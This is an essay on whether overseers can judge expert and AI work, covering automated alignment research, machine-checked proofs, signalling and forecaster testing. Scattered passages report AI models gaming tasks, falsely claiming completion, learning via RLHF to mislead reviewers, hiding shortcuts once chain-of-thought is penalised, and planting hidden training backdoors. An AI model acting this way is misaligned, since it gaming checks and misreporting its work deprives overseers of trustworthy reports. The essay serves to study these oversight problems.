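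A well-meaning expert might ignore the request and supply what he thinks the client really needs, but he might guess wrong. A less honest one can hand over something that looks right and hide its faults. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because this client has at least hired a real expert. He quotes Paul Graham's remark that a company can't make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, since managers without taste can't tell who the great designers are.

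Socrates said much the same about doctors, but Wentworth expects a client who understands a little more to get somewhat better results, even if she never becomes an expert.

An overseer of AI chooses which behaviour to reward rather than whom to hire. In an example from when language models were much weaker, Wentworth imagines someone asking a model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

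A customer who notices a bad purchase can try again, but the boss in this example doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Better tools might help. Wentworth describes an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, placed side by side, so that pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem, but the designer had to know which mistake the pilots were making. People who design tools for overseeing AI need the same kind of knowledge. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to AI to get better at that research first.

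### Is checking easier than doing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike was then at OpenAI, which planned to have AI produce most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it.

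His most relevant example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 hours, split among four reviewers. Yet when separate committees considered the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

This is less impressive than it sounds. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on about 62.5% of them. Committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. And the reviewers are researchers who write such papers, so the figure is weak evidence of what a layperson could do in 12 hours.

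Leike lists exceptions to his principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Most buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to find out whether the pills match the label. Signing your name is easier than telling whether someone else has forged your signature. Work is also harder to check if its author wants to deceive. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If the code might be too dangerous to run, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could even be easier than finding the flaw.

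He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. A review published with Wentworth's post makes a similar point, but adds that a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and follow the reckless plan it suggests.

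In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, to whether checking is generally easy. A commenter on the post suggests that computer scientists find the principle natural because they think so much about problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Wentworth has also pointed out that problems in complexity theory come with an exact statement of what counts as a solution, which the client who wanted seven perpendicular lines did not have.

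Leike and Wentworth disagree more about how much an overseer's knowledge will let her check than about what she should know. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says that people will be able to follow the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". His plan therefore needs overseers to remain experts. He also says that once models take actions that people no longer understand, many current methods will no longer work the same way.

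### Work whose success anyone can see

One reader answered Wentworth that John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that put astronauts on the moon, and could have seen whether one had succeeded without knowing anything about rockets. In Goldman's terms, how to build the rocket was esoteric for Kennedy, but whether it had reached the moon was exoteric.

Offering a reward for success works if a non-expert can recognise success, people believe the reward is real, and someone is able to do the job. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but his contemporaries had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

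Wentworth largely accepted the moon-landing argument. He was more doubtful when another reader said that software clients can check a feature by clicking around to see whether it works. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid someone to write a simple app to track customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he could not tell in advance which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another until he found a good one. A prize for a finished app would have moved that risk to the developers, though the uncle would still have had to describe exactly what he wanted.

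Visible success also does not show how likely failure was. A safe return from the moon does not show whether the crew had a 99% chance of surviving or a 60% chance. Similarly, a model's good behavior so far does not show an AI company how the model would behave with a real opportunity to cause a disaster, and the company cannot safely test this. The reader who proposed the moon-landing test accepted that if people have no way to verify a piece of alignment work, they cannot outsource it to AI or to other people.

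### Judging the work or the way it was made

Suppose someone wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by professors is accurate. She could check what the book says, or look into who wrote it and how. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls the first approach *output-focused* evaluation and the second *process-focused* evaluation. Most people use both. The credentials and track records that Goldman discusses are evidence about the process, while examining an expert's arguments is closer to judging the output.

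Carlsmith notes that researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may have much less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to examine its output more carefully. They can also study the process that produces the output, by looking inside the model or by testing whether good behaviour on tasks they can score carries over to tasks they cannot.

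How well people can evaluate the output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

- In *number-go-up* research, a clear measurement shows whether the work succeeded.
- *Normal science* takes more judgement, but experiments can test the conclusions.
- In *conceptual research*, people can only think about an idea and argue about it.

Some alignment research already produces results that people can check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these failures significantly. A person can check such a result by rerunning the benchmark, but she still has to decide whether the benchmark measures deception or only something that resembles it.

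Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as how a future system might become dangerous or whether a body of evidence shows that it is safe. Philosophers and futurists have long argued about similar questions without settling many of them. He therefore suggests automating the testable research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could run many experiments on ways to help people judge AI work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that do research as well as the best humans without major conceptual advances that people can test only by argument.

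The line between the last two kinds of research is not sharp. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal and found two very different answers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same two numbers. The commenter thought one set of researchers had measured something slightly different from what they believed they were measuring, and that somebody had to work this out by thinking. Carlsmith replied that such an idea still counts as normal science if an experiment can test it once someone has suggested it.

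That reply helps most when an AI system finds a problem in a paper, because a researcher can usually confirm that the paper has overlooked something. If the system finds no problem, she cannot confirm that nothing is missing, as the same commenter pointed out.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, more than in any other field, people can check a piece of work without trusting its author. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. His published proof was 129 pages long.

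In August 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean's small core program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. A reader therefore does not need to understand the 13 million lines or trust Claude.

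A layperson does need to know what Claude proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that people wrote no mathematics for the project except the statement of the theorem, which took one line. Claude's agents wrote thousands of intermediate statements, and caught several false ones by checking one another's work. A reader does not have to check any of these, because Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, could not have accepted a false one. But if the one-line statement had not correctly expressed Fermat's Last Theorem, the kernel would not have detected the error.

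Suppose someone mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so any statement about all such n is automatically true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Lean's manual warns that a check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch *specification risk* and leave people responsible for it.

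This risk is small for Fermat's theorem. The statement uses ideas that schoolchildren learn, and Anthropic used a tool called Comparator to confirm that it matched the version in Lean's main public library. A statement about more advanced mathematics might take an expert to read.

The risk is larger for software, where people often disagree about what a program should do. Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A user might conclude that the program is safe, but the proof does not cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right answers.

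The checking program can have faults too. The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), found a way to make Lean display a tick beside a short, nonsensical proof. When they asked for a piece of text from an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while its compiled code gave the whole text. Together these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on an extra axiom that the compiler can be trusted, which anyone could have seen by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms. Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

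A more serious fault was in the kernel. Lean's release notes (2026) for 28 July, ten days before Claude's run began, describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even under Comparator. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a separate one, and the researcher who found the kernel bug showed that an attacker could exploit the two together. Developers have since fixed both. Anthropic had Claude's proof checked with Comparator and nanoda as well as Lean.

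Lean's manual recommends that a trusted person write the theorem first in high-risk cases, such as those involving unaligned AI. A tool called Comparator then builds the proof in isolation, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the check. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator confirms that the proof is of the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. This is much easier for an overseer than reading the proof, but she still needs to know how to state what she wants. There is no agreed formal statement of what it would mean for a powerful AI system to be safe.

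### Errors that reviewers may miss

Without such a statement, overseers have to judge safety from evidence. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of automated researchers helps to establish that the next is safe. They argue that even if the first generation is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), the plan could lead people to release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

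The difficulty comes from what are called *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Examples include deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable model, and combining many studies into a single estimate of risk.

Human scientists make mistakes on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. They could correct the mistake because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test. But a company that wrongly decides a powerful AI system is safe might release it before anyone discovers the mistake, and the damage could be irreversible.

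Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not make and so may not look for.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.
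- AI researchers that share training and data may make the same mistakes, so many studies may add up to less evidence than they seem to.

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 AI-written papers contain an obvious error and 5 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch all of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. If training then removes everything that reviewers reject, they will approve all 100 papers in the next batch. The research will look perfect, although 5 papers are still wrong. If reviewers also prefer the kind of paper that contains subtle errors, that number could rise.

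As an example of an alien mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but she might not think to check file names. Models may also pick up on much less obvious details that she would not recognise as clues.

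AI systems that do research can produce far more papers than people can, which makes all this worse because hurried reviewers miss more.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't measure it. Many known failures are still easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for two models from earlier in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. An overseer who knows that a task is impossible can recognise both failures, but she would not know the answer to a real research question beforehand.

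Leike hopes that experts will be able to read a human-level AI researcher's work. This addresses the third reason better than the first, because an expert may follow every step of a paper and still miss the kind of error that the AI's training has left in it. Bowkis and colleagues think it would help to choose and train reviewers carefully and to have AI systems point out their own most important decisions, but that this would probably not be enough. They want better ways to break hard judgements into easier ones, as debate tries to do, but warn that some of the smaller judgements will still be hard.

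They also suggest measuring how much reviewers miss. One team would have AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. If the second team found 12 of 20 hidden errors, an overseer would have some idea of how much to trust a review that finds no errors. This figure might overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because the first team can hide only the kinds of error that it or its AI system can make.

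## Do outward signs survive those who gain by faking them?

Levy objects to outward signs because laypeople may not know how much weight a sign deserves. Experts can also make signs less reliable, because if a sign earns trust and trust earns money, experts who don't deserve trust will try to display it too.

### The cost test

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of this problem in a 1973 paper about why employers value education. When people choose to display a sign to gain trust, it separates the reliable from the unreliable only if reliable people can display it more easily.

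Suppose homeowners cannot tell good surveyors from bad ones, and a surveyor they trust earns an extra £30,000 over her career. Preparing for a difficult certification exam costs a good surveyor £10,000 in time and a bad one £50,000. Good surveyors take the exam because they gain £20,000 overall, while bad surveyors don't because they would lose £20,000. Homeowners can then rely on the certificate without knowing any surveying.

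The certificate would no longer distinguish good surveyors from bad ones if a cramming school cut a bad surveyor's costs to £20,000, or if trust became worth £60,000. In either case, bad surveyors would gain £10,000 by taking the exam, so everyone would have a certificate.

A sign can be expensive without separating good experts from bad ones. If a smart office costs every surveyor £20,000, good and bad surveyors will both rent one. The office could still help clients tell them apart if trust were worth more to good surveyors, for example because their clients come back.

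The test doesn't apply to signs that nobody is trying to produce. A nervous witness may sweat, and a careless builder may leave a mess. These signs can be informative because nobody has a reason to fake them, but that may change once people reward them.

Fluency used to be fairly hard to fake, because an impostor had to do much of a physicist's work just to sound like one. Magnus pointed out that language models can write fluently without doing that work. An impostor can now have a model write for him, so fluent writing is weaker evidence of expertise in people as well as in models.

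### Confidence and disclosure

Anyone can sound confident at almost no cost. If listeners reward confidence anyway, bad advisers can profit from it.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates that fitted the results fairly well, while the other gave extreme, overconfident estimates. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*.

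Trusting the more confident person is a reasonable rule among people who have no reason to exaggerate, since those who know more usually feel surer. The rule works badly with advisers who are competing for clients.

Faking confidence is riskier if listeners find out who was right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*. When participants could see advisers' past accuracy, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave confident, inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When this feedback was unavailable or participants had to pay for it, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying the records of confident advisers.

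The last result is the most worrying, because it means that an adviser's confidence can make clients less likely to check his record. A record that clients have to look up may therefore do little to restrain an overconfident adviser. Showing it to them without waiting for them to ask would probably work better.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, even though it gives the listener a reason for caution. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. In one version of the experiment, the participants learned that their adviser gained from high estimates.

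Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when participants knew about their incentive. Participants discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than when they weren't told. The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, like the builder who adds 20 because the homeowner will subtract 10. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

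Disclosing conflicts can still help. A patient who learns that her surgeon profits from operating can get a second opinion, whereas participants in the experiment had only one adviser. But disclosure left the adviser's incentive in place, and participants could correct for it only if they knew how much it had distorted the advice.

### Longer explanations

A language model can produce a long explanation almost as easily as a short one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on how such explanations affect people's trust, with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

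The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of participants who read the model's ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore did not convey much of the information about reliability that the model's probabilities contained.

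In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short, and some gave no reasons. Different participants saw different versions for the same question, so neither the wording nor the length indicated whether the answer was right.

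Participants trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, which is not a meaningful difference.

Participants' trust followed the model's accuracy more closely when the model's wording matched its own probability. The researchers estimated this effect by counting only the cases in which the two matched, such as when an unsure model said it was unsure. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

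The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, and deliberately included many questions that were difficult for these models. Current models would answer far more of them correctly. But the finding about length is about how readers react, and there is no obvious reason why better models would make readers less impressed by long explanations. People may even check less when most of the answers they get are right.

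Matching the wording to the model's probability is useful, but the wording is still easy to fake. A developer could have a model write "I am sure" every time at no extra cost, and the experiment suggests that users would believe it. Users who rely on a chatbot's expressions of doubt are therefore trusting its developer to have made them accurate.

### Displayed reasoning

Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. Users may see the steps themselves, a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display encourages people to defer to AI systems for bad reasons.

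They argue that the display makes a system look like something that thinks, so handing it a judgement seems natural. That alone would not make people defer, since everyone knows people who can think but whose advice they would never take. In their account, people defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do, and the common view of machines as precise and objective encourages this belief.

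Lack and colleagues say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. They did not run an experiment, and most of their evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, mainly in medicine. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, laypeople and primary care doctors received AI advice about skin conditions with explanations, some of them written by a language model. The laypeople relied more heavily on the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

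People with expertise can still be misled. In another study that Lack and colleagues cite, many participants failed to notice that two explanations pointed to opposite features of a case. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some participants said that "the model must know something I don't".

An explanation can increase trust even if its content is irrelevant. Lack and colleagues mention an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people trusted AI answers more when they came with supporting material, even though the material was completely random. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to check it against its source. A link can be a good sign if readers follow it, because a false one would then expose the system. If hardly anyone does, a false link carries little more risk for the system than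 a true one.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons. This advice goes too far for users who can check some of the reasons. A doctor who reads that a model relied on a patient's low potassium can look up the test result. The advice makes more sense for a patient who would read the same sentence and feel reassured without checking it.

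### Training on human approval

A human expert has to work out how to impress clients. Developers can train an AI system to impress people without intending to.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters judge answers by how good they look, so a model that can't find the right answer can still earn a high rating by making a wrong one look right.

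In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people under ordinary training. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive. Wen and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs, and had people judge the models' output before and after training.

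For the reading questions, 35 people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, using a text that ran to thousands of words. For the programs, ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people approved a wrong one. To make the comparison fair, they counted only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

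| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings of chatbots in general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. The judges had not become lazy, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

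Training removed some of the signs the judges relied on. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which a reader could notice without knowing the text. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The model already invented evidence before training, but its inventions became more convincing, and one included realistic statistics.

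Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a judge wrote. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the judges wrote. One passed all of its judge's tests but only 27% of the full set for its problem, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

The programming result partly reflects how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They had no large collection of human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This gave the model no reward for getting harder cases right. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs in much the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The reward is a fair approximation of how a hurried reviewer checks programs, but not of how a careful one does.

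The reading results are harder to explain away. In the first row of the table, the reward was based on ratings from people who had no time limit and had been told to do their best. A model trained with this reward still became much better at misleading people who were in a hurry.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that mistakes in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

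These models were tiny by today's standards, so the figures are of historical interest only. Researchers now have more general ways to study the cause. For instance, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In October 2026, Google published a result about a different sign, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

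### When developers penalise what a model writes

Lack and colleagues worry about how a chain of thought affects users. Overseers can use it to catch cheating, because a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, but the test uses only one list. The model might write in its chain of thought that the program could simply store the answer for that list, and then write the program that way. An overseer who reads this knows to reject the program, even if it passes the test.

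Such a confession is informative largely because the model gains nothing by leaving it out. That changes if training penalises the confession. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, that applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who measured cheating by how often the model wrote about it would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

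In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Despite the penalty, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so an overseer reading it could have caught many of them. But the run was small, and the model might have hidden more in a longer one.

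Models also differ in how easily they can change their reasoning on request. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for such control did not yet exist. A model that can easily write whatever reasoning a reader wants can more easily hide a shortcut. This ability does not show that the model would hide one, but it makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of honest work.

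### Signs that are harder to fake

Unlike sounding sure, being right repeatedly takes knowledge or luck, so a track record is harder to fake than any other sign on Goldman's list. An unreliable expert can still make her record look better by predicting only what is obvious, making vague claims or keeping quiet about her failures, so someone else has to choose the questions and count all the answers.

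Exams can remain reliable signs of skill for the same reason, as long as nobody knows the questions in advance. Leaked questions help a bad candidate look competent, as the cramming school did for bad surveyors. AI developers are similarly tempted to train on material close to a well-known test, which can raise a model's score without improving its work elsewhere.

A statement that harms the speaker can also be hard to fake, because someone who only wanted to be trusted might not accept the harm. A mechanic who tells a customer that her car needs no repair gives up the money he would have made from fixing it. But such a statement is good evidence of honesty only if the loss is large compared with what the speaker could gain from being trusted. A dishonest mechanic might turn down a £50 job to sell the same customer a £3,000 engine the following year.

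An overseer can look for signs inside an AI model, where there is less pressure to please anyone. The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured were a much better guide to accuracy than the explanations. But internal signs can fail too. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs by Wen and colleagues' own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. And if developers began to train models to look good on such a detector, it might fail as the written reasoning did in Google's experiment.

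Lack and colleagues prefer the kind of evidence that doctors already accept for drugs. Doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if trials have shown that it helps a particular group of patients. A trial of an AI system would likewise measure how patients fared when doctors used it, and a persuasive explanation could improve that result only if it led to better treatment.

Trials and track records both depend on someone eventually finding out which answers were right. A hospital can learn whether its patients recovered, but an AI company that asks a model whether its successor is safe may have no earlier answers of that kind to check.

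## Does success on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Goldman uses an eclipse prediction to explain how laypeople can score experts without learning their subject. Suppose an astronomer says in 2000 that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. The prediction is esoteric when she makes it, because hardly anyone who hears it can tell whether it is true. It becomes exoteric on the day itself, when people in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. If she is repeatedly right about such things, laypeople can infer that she knows something they don't, even if they have no idea what it is.

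Laypeople can score repairs in the same way. Someone who doesn't know why an air conditioner stopped can still see whether it starts again after a technician works on it. Goldman adds that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones do. A patient whose cold clears up a week after he takes a pill his doctor prescribed has learned little about the doctor, because most colds clear up in a week anyway.

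An expert could also be right by luck, but this is less likely when there are many possible answers. Someone who guesses whether it will rain tomorrow may well be right, but someone who guesses which of 10,000 medicines will cure a patient almost certainly won't be.

These examples all have answers that are simply right or wrong. Many experts give probabilities instead, and these are harder to score.

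### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry, so a tester has to look at many forecasts together. One simple test compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. If it rained on 37 days out of 100, the forecasts for all 100 days should average about 37%.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test. He adds up his forecasts and compares the total with the number of rainy days so far. If his total is too low, he says 100%. If it is too high, he says 0%, and if the two are equal, he says 50%. This amounts to saying 50% on the first day and then always predicting that yesterday's weather will continue:

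| Day | Forecast | Weather | Total of forecasts | Rainy days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | Rain | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 100% | Dry | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | Dry | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0% | Rain | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 100% | Dry | 3.5 | 3 |

The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast will be within half a percentage point of the true share, whatever the weather. But he was wrong on three of the five days when he claimed to be certain.

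He would fail a stricter test. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days when he says 70%, about 20% of the days when he says 20%, and so on. It rained on only one of the three days when the forecaster in the table said 100%.

But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass this test by picking some of his forecasts at random. If he followed a fixed rule, the weather might be dry whenever he gave rain a chance of 50% or more and wet whenever he gave it less, and he would fail badly. If he picks some forecasts at random, no pattern of weather can reliably make him fail this way.

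A later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew how nature chose the weather, including any chances involved, could work out the right probability for each day, and so would be calibrated. A standard theorem about games between two opponents shows that if he has a good reply to each of nature's methods, he also has a single randomised method that works against all of them. He can use that method without knowing anything about nature.

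Calibration is also a low standard for someone who does know the subject. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps you decide when to carry an umbrella.

The obvious response is to design a better test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this will not work if three conditions hold:

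- the tester uses only the forecasts that the expert actually made and the outcomes that followed
- an expert who knows the true probabilities will very probably pass, whatever those probabilities are
- the forecaster knows how the test works and can randomise

If such a test guarantees a real expert at least a 95% chance of passing, an ignorant forecaster can bring his own chance as close to 95% as he likes, however much data the tester collects.

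She can do better by giving up one of the conditions. She could ask the expert for a complete theory in advance, including what he would forecast after every possible run of weather, but forecasters don't usually publish anything like that. She could also fail anyone whose forecasts don't fit what she already knows about the weather, though a layperson may not know enough to do this.

Another option is to make the trick too difficult. Foster and Vohra describe a test, devised by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. To be sure of passing, a forecaster has to be able to find the factors, while the tester only has to multiply them together.

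These theorems describe what a clever impostor could do, but many real experts do much worse. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored ten-year forecasts by political and economic pundits. Optimists gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. A poor calibration record is therefore good evidence against an expert, even though a good one is only weak evidence in her favour.

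### Comparing two forecasters

Laypeople often have to choose between two experts, which is easier than testing one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The tester needs no knowledge of the subject and can make the test as reliable as she likes within a fixed number of forecasts.

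The comparison depends on how much probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose that every day for 30 days, one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the other gives 50%, and it rains on 24 of those days. If the tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual weather, the first forecaster's result is about 325 times higher. The tester can calculate this without knowing why it rains.

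A rival makes such a difference because, without one, an ignorant forecaster can pass off his ignorance as reasonable uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a region will have rain on 80% of days or on 20%. Someone who hasn't seen the coin can defend starting with a forecast of 50%, since that was the right figure before the toss. But he looks much worse next to a forecaster who knows how the coin landed. If he learns from the weather and moves towards the correct figure, the test may no longer distinguish the two, but by then their forecasts are so similar that it hardly matters which of them people follow.

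The guarantee assumes that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report that when none does, they can all produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to pick out someone who knows the truth. An ignorant forecaster could also copy his rival if he saw her forecasts first. The guarantee also requires both experts to answer the same questions, so it doesn't cover two surgeons with different patients.

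### When everyone follows the best record

Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show that publishing every expert's record, so that people can follow whoever has the best one, can backfire if the experts themselves follow that person too.

In the simulation, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possible rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her opinion, and some make larger errors in revising than others. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far.

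Huang compared a version in which the scientists formed their opinions only from their own tosses with one in which they also took advice from the scientists with the best records. Some listened only to the top 5% and others to as many as half of the community, and they gave the advice different weights. Across 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the communities that took advice were less accurate. The most consulted scientists were also much less likely to have the most accurate opinions.

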